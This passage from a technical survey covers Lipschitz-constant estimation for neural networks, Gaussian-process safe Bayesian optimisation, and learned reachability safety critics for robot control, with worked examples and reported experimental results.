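For example, suppose a network has two layers with a ReLU between them. The first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the second halves the first value and doubles the second. Each layer has norm 2, so the bound is 4. But the network outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), so its true constant is 1. Ten copies of this network in sequence still have a constant of 1, while the product of the norms exceeds a million.

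Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, present a tighter method, LipSDP. If the input of a hidden unit changes by Δy, its ReLU output changes by some Δφ between 0 and Δy, so

Δφ · (Δy − Δφ) ≥ 0.

Let Δx and Δf be the changes in the network's input and output. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for a constant L and nonnegative weights t_i, one for each hidden unit, such that

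L²·‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2·Σ t_i·Δφ_i·(Δy_i − Δφ_i)

for all values of Δx and Δφ. The right-hand side is never negative for a real ReLU network, so ‖Δf‖ never exceeds L·‖Δx‖. A semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex optimisation problem, finds the weights that give the smallest L.

In the example, L = 1 works with t₁ = 0.25 and t₂ = 4. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is then

(Δx₁ − Δφ₁/2)² + (Δx₂ − 2·Δφ₂)²,

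which is never negative. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant, where the product of norms gave 4. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also uses one weight per unit, although the general theorem in the 2019 paper allowed a wider set.

LipSDP can still overestimate the Lipschitz constant. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but LipSDP gives 2. Its inequalities allow both units to have slope 1 at once, but one unit is always off. The bound can be tighter on a smaller region. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the first unit has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, and using these values gives the correct constant. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) applies this idea to deep networks and proves that narrower slope ranges never make the bound larger.

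The main difficulty is computing time. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, note that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard. They split LipSDP's one large constraint into several smaller ones without loosening the bound. EP-LipSDP, a variant in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), reformulates the calculation as an eigenvalue problem and keeps the same bound. Still, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as generally much less scalable than the product of norms. Knuth and colleagues could not use LipSDP on their networks, some of which had 4,000 hidden units, so they estimated all three constants from samples.

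A bound on a fitted network does not by itself bound the real system. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, limits the product of norms during training, but points out that the resulting planner enforces safety in the learned model and not in the environment. Write L_m for the learned model's constant. The triangle inequality gives

L_f − L_m ≤ L_err ≤ L_f + L_m.

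Suppose L_m is 1.1, but the true dynamics have a constant L_f of 3 because of an icy patch missing from the data. Then L_err is at least 1.9, however accurately the engineer has calculated L_m. To get an upper bound on L_err from a bound on the network, the engineer also needs an upper bound on L_f, which must come from a source other than the network.

### A Lipschitz constant or a Gaussian-process norm?

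Gaussian-process methods use a different smoothness assumption, either instead of L or in addition to it. The designer chooses a *kernel*, a function that determines how strongly values at different points are related. Each kernel defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and a norm that measures how rough each function is. The safety proofs require a number B at least as large as the norm of the true function. B partly determines the width of the interval μ ± β·σ, so if B is too small, the interval may miss the true value.

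An engineer can give L a physical meaning, such as degrees of slope per metre. B, the bound on the norm, is much harder to interpret. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews many ways to express the norm and finds none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Numerical methods generally give lower bounds, which can be too small, like the steepest slope in the data.

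The norm assumption is also stronger than the Lipschitz assumption. With the common squared exponential kernel, scaled to have variance 1, a function with norm B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B divided by the kernel's length scale. But a function with a small Lipschitz constant can have an infinite norm. For example, the distance to the nearest of two obstacles has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its norm under this kernel is infinite because it has a kink halfway between them. In return for the stronger assumption, the Gaussian process gives intervals that narrow as repeated measurements average out the noise.

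In one experiment, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tests whether the interval with β = 2, a common choice in practice, contains the whole function. The experiment used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each function. On average, the interval failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The check was demanding because it covered inputs from −2 to 2, while the data came only from 0 to 1.

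Further tests used SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a controller, for example, while trying only settings it has certified as safe. With β = 2, 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function tried an unsafe setting. With the correct norm and a permitted failure probability of 1%, none did. With the norm wrongly set to 2.5, 1,338 did. The full comparison covers 100 functions with 10,000 runs each:

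| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that did not get started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

Performance measures where the chosen setting's value falls between the safety threshold and the best possible value. The rates of 28.62% and 13.38% are for the worst function, and the averages are much lower. But someone tuning a real controller has only one function and does not know in advance whether it is a bad case. Choosing a large B to be cautious can also prevent a run from starting, as happened in over two-thirds of runs with B = 20.

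Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO) certifies settings with the m/L certificate alone, after subtracting the noise bound E from the margin. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to try next, so a bad kernel or a bad β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If L and E are valid, every setting LoSBO tries is safe with certainty. However, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee that exploration will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach.

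The experiments do not show how LoSBO behaves when L is wrong. L was 1.1 times the true function's steepest slope on a fine grid. SafeOpt was tested with a norm four times too small, but LoSBO had no equivalent test. LoSBO also had some extra protection because E was set to twice the largest possible noise. This prevents false alarms when a safe setting near the threshold happens to give a low reading, but it could also hide the effects of a slightly low L.

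### The cost of many dimensions

Even a correct L may require more data than anyone can collect. Suppose every measurement certifies a radius of 0.1 and the task is to cover a unit cube in d dimensions. In the sup norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, each measurement certifies a cube of side 0.2. Five of these fit along each axis, so covering the unit cube takes 5^d measurements. That is 25 measurements in two dimensions and about 244 million in twelve, which would take almost eight years at one measurement per second.

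A robot that needs only a route can avoid most of these measurements. Five are enough to cover a straight corridor of length 1 and width only 0.2 along one axis, in any number of dimensions. It therefore helps to collect data near the paths the robot is likely to use.

SafeOpt and LoSBO search the certified region on a grid, which becomes impractical above about three dimensions. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* also presents LoS-GP-UCB, which searches inside the certified balls without a grid. This saves computation but doesn't change the radius that each measurement certifies.

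### Local constants and the choice of distance

A local Lipschitz constant can keep one cliff from reducing every certified radius on the map. Suppose the rover has a margin of 10° and the slope changes by at most 2° per metre within 3 m of it. The local constant would allow a radius of 10/2 = 5 m, but it applies only within 3 m, so the certified radius is 3 m. In general, the certified radius is the smaller of m/L and the distance over which L is valid. Knuth and colleagues likewise estimate the error's Lipschitz constant only inside the trusted domain, because it may be larger outside.

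Local Lipschitz constants still require outside knowledge to show that no part of a region is steeper than its constant allows. Splitting the data among many regions also leaves fewer samples for each.

The choice of distance can matter just as much. The braking car from earlier has the safety function p − v²/10, which changes by at most 1 per metre and 4 per m/s at speeds up to 20 m/s. If the distance between two states is |Δp| + |Δv|, then L = 4, and a margin of 10 certifies a change of up to 2.5 m in position or 2.5 m/s in speed. If the distance is |Δp| + 4·|Δv|, then L = 1, and the same margin certifies a change of up to 10 m or 2.5 m/s, which is four times as far in position with no new data.

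Changing the distance metric without recalculating L can make the certificate false. In d dimensions, the Euclidean distance between two points can be up to √d times their sup-norm distance, so an L calculated for Euclidean distance may have to be √d times as large for the sup norm, or about 3.5 times as large in twelve dimensions.

### Contacts

Contacts can make the dynamics discontinuous. Suppose a robot finger moves towards a heavy block at 1 m/s and stops dead on contact. If two starting positions differ by 1 mm, the finger may hit the block within the next time step from one but not from the other. The resulting speeds then differ by 1 m/s, a slope of 1,000 m/s per metre. If the positions differ by 0.1 mm, the slope is 10,000 m/s per metre. The slope grows without limit as the positions get closer, so no finite L_f covers every such pair.

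An estimate from samples may not reveal a jump in the dynamics at contact. Slopes between points on opposite sides of the jump have no upper limit, so with enough such pairs the maximum slopes approach a Fréchet distribution, and a good test should reject the reverse Weibull fit. But if contact happens in only a small part of the domain, the samples may contain no such pairs, and the procedure would then return a constant that is valid only for free motion.

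Some simulators avoid the jump by treating contact as a stiff spring, which makes L_f finite but very large. In a one-millisecond step, a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m changes the speed of a 1 kg object by 0.1 m/s for each millimetre of compression, or 100 m/s per metre. If metres and metres per second count equally in the distance between states, L_f is at least about 100, and the bound on an initial difference of one micrometre grows to about a metre after three steps.

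Other functions are continuous but infinitely steep at one point. For example, an object dropped from height z lands at a speed of √(19.6·z) m/s, and the slope of this function is infinite at z = 0. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* shows that LoSBO's proof still works if the safety function drops by at most φ(d), rather than L·d, over a distance d, where φ is continuous and strictly increasing and φ(0) = 0. For landing speed, φ(d) = √(19.6·d) works, so a margin of 1 m/s covers height changes of up to 5 cm. This extension does not cover jumps, where the function changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small distance.

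If the jumps between two states add up to at most J, the next states differ by at most L_f·δ + J. A planner can add J to the width of its tube at every step where contact is possible. With J = 1 m/s, this helps only if the robot can tolerate that much uncertainty in speed. Otherwise the planner has to keep the whole tube clear of contact, or check separately that the cases with and without contact are both safe.

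## How does a critic learn reachability without a dynamics model?

Tubes and safety filters need a model that predicts the next state. A model-free learner trains a critic using only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A critic normally estimates a sum of future rewards or costs, but a safety critic has to estimate the worst safety margin that will ever occur, so it needs a different update.

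### Why a sum of costs is not enough

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, describe additive payoffs as unsuitable for reasoning about safety. Suppose the rover's slope limit is 25°, and it pays a cost of 1 at each step for every degree above 20°. It can take either of two routes:

| Route | Slopes | Costs | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Worst safety margin |
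|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23°, 23°, 23°, 23° | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 10.3 | 2° |
| B | 20°, 20°, 26°, 20° | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 4.9 | −1° |

The sum favours route B, which breaks the limit. The worst margin favours route A, which never does.

The designer could instead assign a cost of 1 to each violation and 0 to every other step, so that the sum is zero exactly when the rover stays safe. But this cost gives no warning as the rover approaches the limit, and discounting gives distant violations almost no weight. At γ = 0.95, a violation 100 steps ahead adds only 0.006 to the sum. Many safe-learning methods use a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the expected sum of costs below a budget. With a budget of 0.01, a policy could commit that violation on every run and still satisfy the constraint.

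### The discounted safety update

As before, let g be the safety function, with a threshold of zero, and let V(s) be the worst margin from state s onwards under the best policy. With s′ as the next state and no disturbance, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for V is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

The grid calculation starts from V = g. The starting point matters because the equation also has wrong solutions, as *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) points out. If no margin is ever below −10, then V = −50 at every state satisfies the equation, because the smaller of g(s) and −50 is always −50. A neural network starts from random weights, so training could get stuck at a wrong solution.

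Their remedy was to subtract the largest possible margin M from every margin, so that none is positive, and then multiply by γ at each step. The new equation has only one solution, but adding M back gives values that are too optimistic. With M = 10 and γ = 0.95, a state ten steps before an unavoidable violation with margin −1 gets a value of 10 − 0.95¹⁰ · 11 = 3.4. A positive value therefore does not prove safety. If the worst moment always comes within k steps, the value has to exceed M · (1 − γᵏ), which is 4.0 for k = 10.

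Fisac and colleagues' update comes from treating 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends after the current step. If it ends, the worst margin is g(s). If it continues, the worst margin is the smaller of g(s) and the value of the next state. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

This update is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two estimates closer together. If two estimates of V differ by at most D, their updated versions differ by at most γD, because the g terms are identical and taking a minimum or maximum never widens a gap. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting estimate. At γ = 0.95, 100 updates reduce an initial error of 60 to less than 0.4.

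The solution depends on γ and can have the wrong sign. The braking car that starts 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s has margins of 30, 12.5, 0, −7.5 and −10, so its true value is −10. The update gives −6.4 at γ = 0.95, which has the right sign, but +3.1 at γ = 0.8, even though the car will crash. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true value, so practitioners often raise γ gradually during training.

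### A transition in place of the dynamics

To find the best action, the update for V needs to know where each action would lead. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, avoids this by giving every state-action pair its own value Q(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, the critic's target is

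y = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

The learner then moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards y. The dynamics f do not appear in the formula because the recorded s′ is already f(s, a). The maximum is now over actions in s′, which the critic can compare without knowing which states they lead to.

Suppose the car had a margin of 12.5 when it took some action, and the critic's value for that action was 5. The best value at the next state is −4. With γ = 0.95, the target is 0.625 − 3.8 = −3.175, and with α = 0.1 the critic's value drops from 5 to about 4.2. Updates like this spread the low value of a crash backwards through the recorded transitions, one step at a time.

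When states and actions are continuous, a neural network represents Q, and training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. Finding the action that maximizes Q directly would be slow, so a second network, the actor, learns to choose actions with high Q. Fisac and colleagues compared their Q-learning results with analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times as many as a grid can practically handle.

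Without a dynamics model, the learner still needs transitions that include dangerous states and the margin g(s) at every recorded state. The transitions usually come from a simulator.

### Reaching a goal safely

A rover that parks forever is safe but achieves nothing. In a reach-avoid task, it must enter a target set without breaking the constraint on the way. Let ℓ(s) be a function that is positive inside the target and negative outside. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, score a trajectory by choosing the best moment to stop, then taking the smaller of ℓ at that moment and the worst margin so far. They work with costs, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs. The undiscounted equation is

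V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

The inner maximum compares stopping now with carrying on, and the outer minimum makes sure that any violation spoils the result.

The learner cannot find the states that can reach the target safely by taking the overlap between the states that can reach the target and the states that can stay safe. The overlap can include a state where a rover can do either one but not both, for example if the only road to the target crosses a ravine. It can also leave out a state where the rover is sliding towards a cliff that it cannot avoid forever, but can still reach the target before the edge.

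Hsu and colleagues discount this equation as before. If the episode ends now, the rover has succeeded only if it is already safe and inside the target:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · min{ ℓ(s), g(s) } + γ · min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

The early ending now makes the value pessimistic. Suppose g is 5 throughout, and ℓ is −2 at the start, −1 after one step and 1 after two, when the rover reaches the target. At γ = 0.95 the value of the starting state is 0.755, so the state counts as a success. At γ = 0.5 the value is −1, so it counts as a failure even though the rover reaches the target in two steps. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of successful states only grows as γ increases and never includes a state that should fail. Under mild conditions, it approaches the exact set as γ approaches 1.

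Hsu and colleagues compared their update with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated particle that moved steadily upwards and could steer only left or right around obstacles. Q-learning received a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for failure. It found a reasonable reach-avoid set only with a suitable penalty, and even then its paths often passed close to the obstacles. On a second map with two thin obstacles, it failed to steer around them when it started from much of the area below. The reach-avoid critic was correct almost everywhere. The two methods used different discount factors in the first test, 0.95 and 0.9999, which may explain some of the difference there.

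### A value function that keeps the right sign

Li and colleagues discount differently. They multiply the next value by γ instead of mixing in an early ending:

V(s) = max over u of min over d of min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), γ · V(s′) } },

where u is the control and d is a bounded disturbance. This discount shrinks the exact value without changing its sign. In the example with a target two steps away, the value is 0.90 at γ = 0.95 and 0.25 at γ = 0.5, so the state counts as a success in both cases. There is therefore no need to raise γ during training. The update is also a contraction, by the same argument as before.

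In the one-variable example x′ = 1.01·x + 0.01·(u + d), the discount gives the value equation a single solution at the jump, x = 0.5. At that point, full control against the worst disturbance gives x′ = 0.505 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.5, so the system stays where it is. Its safety margin, x + 2, is 2.5, and its target function, ℓ = −x − 1, is −1.5. Without a discount, the equation is V = min{2.5, max{−1.5, V}}, and every number from −1.5 to 2.5 satisfies it. A critic could therefore settle on +1, which would classify the state as a success. With the discount, the equation becomes V = min{2.5, max{−1.5, γV}}, and only V = 0 satisfies it.

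To the left of 0.5, the distance from 0.5 grows by 1% per step. The closer the system starts to 0.5, the longer it takes to reach the target. We calculate the following approximate values from the definitions:

| Starting x | Steps to enter the target | Undiscounted value | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 273 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| 0.49 | 504 | 0.5 | 0.0024 |
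| 0.5 | never | −1.5 | 0 |

As the start approaches 0.5, the number of steps grows without limit, so the discounted value falls smoothly to zero. It is also zero from every start to the right of 0.5.

This fits Li and colleagues' theorem that V is Lipschitz with constant max(L_g, L_ℓ) if γL_f < 1, where L_g and L_ℓ are the Lipschitz constants of g and ℓ. At γ = 0.995 the condition fails. The value no longer jumps at 0.5, but near that point it behaves roughly like the square root of the distance from 0.5, so its slope is unbounded.

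A smaller γ can make positive values too small for a neural network to distinguish reliably from zero. At γ = 0.95, for example, the value at x = 0.4 is about one ten-millionth. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that a small γ can make the learned set too conservative, while a large one can make learning unstable. A smaller γ also favours policies that reach the target quickly.

### How smooth is the Fisac-style value?

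Fisac and colleagues' value function has a similar smoothness bound. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, prove that if γL_f < 1, its Lipschitz constant L_V satisfies

L_V ≤ L_g · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

To see where the fraction comes from, consider two states a distance δ apart. The first term of the update differs between them by at most (1 − γ) · L_g · δ. If the future determines the minimum, the second term differs by at most γ · L_V · L_f · δ, because the next states are at most L_f · δ apart. Therefore

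L_V ≤ (1 − γ) · L_g + γ · L_f · L_V,

and solving for L_V gives the fraction. If the present margin determines the minimum instead, the difference is at most L_g · δ.

With γ = 0.95, the bounds compare as follows. To make them comparable, L_g is 1 and, for Li and colleagues' value, so is L_ℓ:

| L_f | Bound for the Fisac-style value | Bound for Li and colleagues' value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
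| 1.04 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 20 | 1 |
| 1.06 | none | none |

At L_f = 1.05, γL_f is 0.9975, so the fraction is 0.05/0.0025 = 20. A value of 2 then supports a radius of 0.1 under the Fisac-style bound, compared with 2 under Li and colleagues' bound. The practical difference is smaller because Li and colleagues' values shrink with the time needed to reach the target. At γ = 0.95, a 58-step route reduces the value by the same factor of 20. The Fisac-style value can also be positive at an unsafe state, so smoothness alone does not make it a certificate.

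Nakamura and colleagues wanted the bound for robots that learn from camera images. There is no formula for how far an image is from a failure such as a spilled bag of sweets, so people label images as safe or failed and a network learns g from the labels. If the network is trained only to separate the two classes, its output tends to jump at the boundary, which makes L_g large. Nakamura and colleagues added a penalty on steep gradients. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest one-step change in the learned margin from an average of 1.2 to 0.17, with similar classification accuracy.

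They then used the critic in a filter that changes the robot's actions as little as possible. On a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 38% of trials and spilled in 62%. The filter with the smooth margin prevented all spills and raised the success rate to 80%. Without the gradient penalty, the filter also prevented spills, but the arm often stalled and succeeded in only 38% of trials. These results show the practical benefit of a smooth g but do not verify the Lipschitz bound. With the critic's γ of 0.995, the bound would require L_f below about 1.005, and nobody measured L_f for the learned image representation.

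### Combining safety with reward

A robot usually has a task besides staying safe. Constrained actor-critic methods therefore train one critic for reward and another for safety. In a constrained Markov decision process, the actor typically maximises

expected reward − λ · (expected cost − budget),

and the learner raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the budget. A single λ covers all states, so a policy can compensate for danger in one place by being very safe elsewhere.

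Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL, 2022) replaces the budget with a condition at each state. The current policy must keep the worst margin nonnegative wherever some policy can do so. The safety critic uses the discounted safety update, but with the action the current policy would take in s′ instead of the best one. Its value therefore describes the current policy's safety, which may be worse than the best achievable. The multiplier becomes a function λ(s) with its own network. λ(s) rises where the safety value is negative, which makes the actor give more weight to safety there. The actor should only try to limit the violation from states where no policy can avoid one.

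The critics, actor and multiplier all depend on one another, so the RCRL proof uses different learning speeds for them, with the critics fastest, then the actor, then the multiplier. The slower ones barely change while a faster one learns, and under the proof's assumptions the process converges to a local optimum.

Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO, 2023) extends the idea to random outcomes, where one start can lead to both safe and unsafe trajectories. It learns an estimate p(s) of the probability of a future violation, along with a critic for reward, V_r, and one for discounted violations, V_c. The actor maximises

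(1 − p(s)) · (V_r(s) − λ · V_c(s)) − p(s) · V_c(s).

The actor pursues reward subject to the safety constraint when p is near 0, but when p is near 1 it ignores reward and tries to return to safety with as few violations as possible. RESPO's convergence result also concerns a local optimum and requires different learning speeds.

### One value for both objectives

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the objectives in the critic instead of the actor. They learn a safety critic Q_safe for the current policy and a joint critic Q. Leaving out disturbances and random outcomes, the joint update is

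Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ r, g(s) } + γ · min{ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), Q_safe(s, a) },

where r is the immediate reward, which is never negative. The safety value acts as a cap on the return. An action that leads to a violation has a negative cap, so no amount of reward can make it look better than a safe action with a positive value.

The cap can also distort the choice between safe actions. Suppose one action has a return of 80 and a safety value of 2, while another has a return of 30 and a safety value of 3. Ignoring the small first term, their joint values are proportional to 2 and 3, so the policy picks the action with the lower return. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply all safety margins by a constant K. With K = 50, the caps become 100 and 150, which are above both returns, so the policy picks the action with the higher return.

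Their theorem gives a sufficient value,

K* = (2 − γ) · R_max / ((1 − γ) · δ),

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the lowest unscaled safety value that the safe policies under consideration can have within the safe set. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K* is 1,010. If δ is zero, no finite K is enough for this theorem. A further result then shows that the loss of reward vanishes as K grows, provided that a policy can keep a small extra margin at little cost in reward.

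The two critics also influence each other, because the joint critic determines the policy, the policy determines the safety values, and the safety values cap the joint critic's values. A tiny change in the joint critic's Q-values can switch the policy to a different action and abruptly change its safety values, so the combined update may not be a contraction. Rao and colleagues let the safety critic learn much faster than the joint critic and prove that learning converges to the best reward achievable by a safe policy.

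The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, and it assumes that learning settles near a joint critic whose policy is already safe throughout the safe set. It does not show that training will reach such a critic from any starting point. It also assumes that the sampled targets are correct on average, which is difficult to ensure when outcomes are random. Suppose g(s) = 1 and the next safety value is equally likely to be 5 or −3. The expected next value is 1, so the correct target is min{1, 1} = 1. A learner that samples one outcome at a time computes min{1, 5} = 1 or min{1, −3} = −3, which average −1.

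Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated control tasks with an adversary that disturbed the robot. They trained it five times on each task and ran 300 evaluations of each trained policy. The table gives average reward and cost per episode for four of the tasks. The safety filter switches to a backup policy near danger, and SAC-Lag uses a single multiplier λ:

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | SAC-Lag |
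|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267; cost 0.03 | 1,170; cost 0 | 755; cost 0.40 |
| Walker | 2,870; cost 0 | 973; cost 0 | 701; cost 0.27 |
| Ant with speed limit (v0) | 941; cost 0 | 674; cost 0.05 | 1,252; cost 0.12 |
| Walker with speed limit (v0) | 1,842; cost 0.01 | 547; cost 0.35 | 462; cost 0.76 |

JointSAC had an average cost of at most 0.03 on every task and earned the highest reward on six of the 11. Any method that earned substantially more reward on a task also had a higher cost there. The safety filter was about as safe as JointSAC on most tasks but usually earned much less. JointSAC's cost was not always zero, though. If each unsafe episode on Hopper had a cost of 1, about 45 of the 1,500 evaluations were unsafe.

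### What the theorems say about a trained network

The convergence theorem for reach-avoid Q-learning applies to a table with one entry for each state-action pair. The learner must keep trying every pair, and its learning rates must shrink at a suitable speed. A neural network does not meet these conditions, because changing its weights to correct the value at one state also changes the values at others. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their deep-learning version has no convergence guarantee, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that JointSAC's policies have no safety guarantee. Rao and colleagues also had to tune K by hand, because very large values can make training unstable.

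A contraction provides one way to check a trained critic, using the Bellman residual. The residual at a state is the difference between the critic's value there and the value given by its update. Akametalu and colleagues cite a classical result that if the residual is at most ε at every state, the critic is within ε/(1 − γ) of the exact solution. At γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.01 allows an error of up to 1. In Li and colleagues' example, the value at x = 0.4 is only 0.024, so the residual would have to be below 0.00024 everywhere to prove that the critic has the right sign there. Training measures the average squared residual on sampled states, which can be tiny even if the residual is large at a few states. Li and colleagues warn that their actor-critic training often stops at a suboptimal solution with a critic loss near zero.

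Hsu and colleagues measured how often their trained critics predicted success when the learned policy failed. The exact discounted solution would never classify a state as a success if no policy could succeed from it. The critics' false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. Some of these errors may come from a poor policy rather than a wrong prediction about what is possible, but the robot would fail in either case.

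The choice of training actions also affects the critic, because a safety critic learns mostly from its own actor's cautious actions, while a filter has to evaluate the riskier actions of a task policy. Nakamura and colleagues therefore took half of their training trajectories from the safety actor and half from the task policy. When they left out the task policy's trajectories, the filter made erratic corrections, and the arm spilled sweets in 20% of trials of a deliberately unsafe lift.

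## Why does the Lipschitz argument weaken in actor-critic learning?

A trained safety critic can be used to infer that nearby states are safe only if the long-run value is Lipschitz with a usable constant L_V, and the critic is close to that value for the actions the robot will take. When both conditions hold and the critic's value is m at one state, every state within m/L_V of it should be safe. The conditions can fail for mathematical reasons that would remain with unlimited data and perfect training, or because of gaps in the data or the optimisation that fits the networks.

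### When nearby futures separate

The condition γL_f < 1 guarantees a Lipschitz value. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, examine what can happen without it, for the ordinary discounted sum of costs under a fixed policy. They use the *maximal Lyapunov exponent* λ, which is the long-run rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. A small initial gap δ grows to about δ·e^{λt} after t steps. Formally, λ is the limit of

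(1/t) · ln(gap after t steps / initial gap)

as the initial gap goes to zero and then t goes to infinity.

Their theorem covers deterministic policies in a bounded state space where the dynamics, cost and policy are all locally Lipschitz. If λ < −ln γ, the value is Lipschitz at the starting state. If λ > −ln γ, it is only *Hölder continuous*, which means that

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ C · d(s, s′)^α, with α = −ln γ / λ.

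An exponent of 1 would give the Lipschitz condition, but an exponent below 1 allows the slope between two states to grow without limit as they get closer.

The exponent α depends on how fast trajectories separate and how fast discounting shrinks later costs. A gap δ takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps to grow to the size of the whole state space. After that, the two trajectories may have completely different costs, but discounting multiplies those costs by at most γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ), which equals δ^α.

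With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1. A state change of 0.0001 then permits a value change of C × 0.0001^0.1, or about 0.4C, compared with 0.0001 times the constant under a Lipschitz bound. Halving the change permitted at α = 0.1 would require measuring the state about a thousand times more accurately.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the change, but Wang and colleagues show that a simple system reaches it. The state lies between −1 and 1, and the policy multiplies it by some θ > 1 at each step, stopping at the ends of the range. The cost at each step is the distance from zero. If the system starts at exactly 0, it never moves and its total cost is 0. With θ = 1.105, which gives λ = 0.1, we calculate that a system starting at 0.0001 reaches 1 after 93 steps and has a discounted total cost of about 44 out of a possible 100. λ is positive because the resting point at 0 is unstable,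 even though the system isn't chaotic.

In the one-variable example from Li and colleagues, γ was 0.995 and gaps grew by 1% per step, so the same formula gives α = 0.50. This matches the square-root behavior of the discounted reach-avoid value near x = 0.5, described earlier.

*On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) extends these results to random transitions, with Hölder exponent ln(1/γ)/ln L when the Lipschitz constant L of the transitions exceeds 1/γ. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) proves that the value of a Lipschitz policy in a Lipschitz environment is always Hölder continuous. Discounting therefore removes the jumps that an undiscounted value can have, but the value may still be too steep for a useful certificate.

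### Evidence from simulated robots

Wang and colleagues prove that the same exponent governs how the total cost changes with the policy's parameters, which the actor adjusts. They tested this by sampling parameters around a random starting point, with standard deviation σ, and measuring the variance of the total cost. If the cost is Lipschitz there, the variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², so a log-log plot of variance against σ has a slope of about 2 or more.

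At γ = 0.9, the slope for an inverted pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, the estimated Hölder exponent was only about 0.43. The cost curve of a one-legged hopper was almost straight at γ = 0.8, rough at 0.9, and had no visible gradient at 0.99, a common setting. Each total covered only the first 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues note that differentiable dynamics give a smooth total over a finite horizon, so strictly speaking the plots show extreme steepness rather than a true fractal.

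An exponent of 0.1 is realistic for walking robots. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) reports exponents between 0.13 and 0.17 for one trained agent on three simulated walking tasks. With another agent, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after 50 steps and large differences in total reward.

### Smooth values from rough dynamics

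γL_f < 1 is a sufficient condition for smoothness, not a necessary one. L_f is the largest stretch in any single step, while λ averages the stretching along a trajectory. Suppose a system triples small gaps on odd steps and divides them by four on even steps. L_f is 3, so the condition requires γ below 0.33. But gaps shrink by a quarter every two steps, so the value is Lipschitz for every γ below 1.

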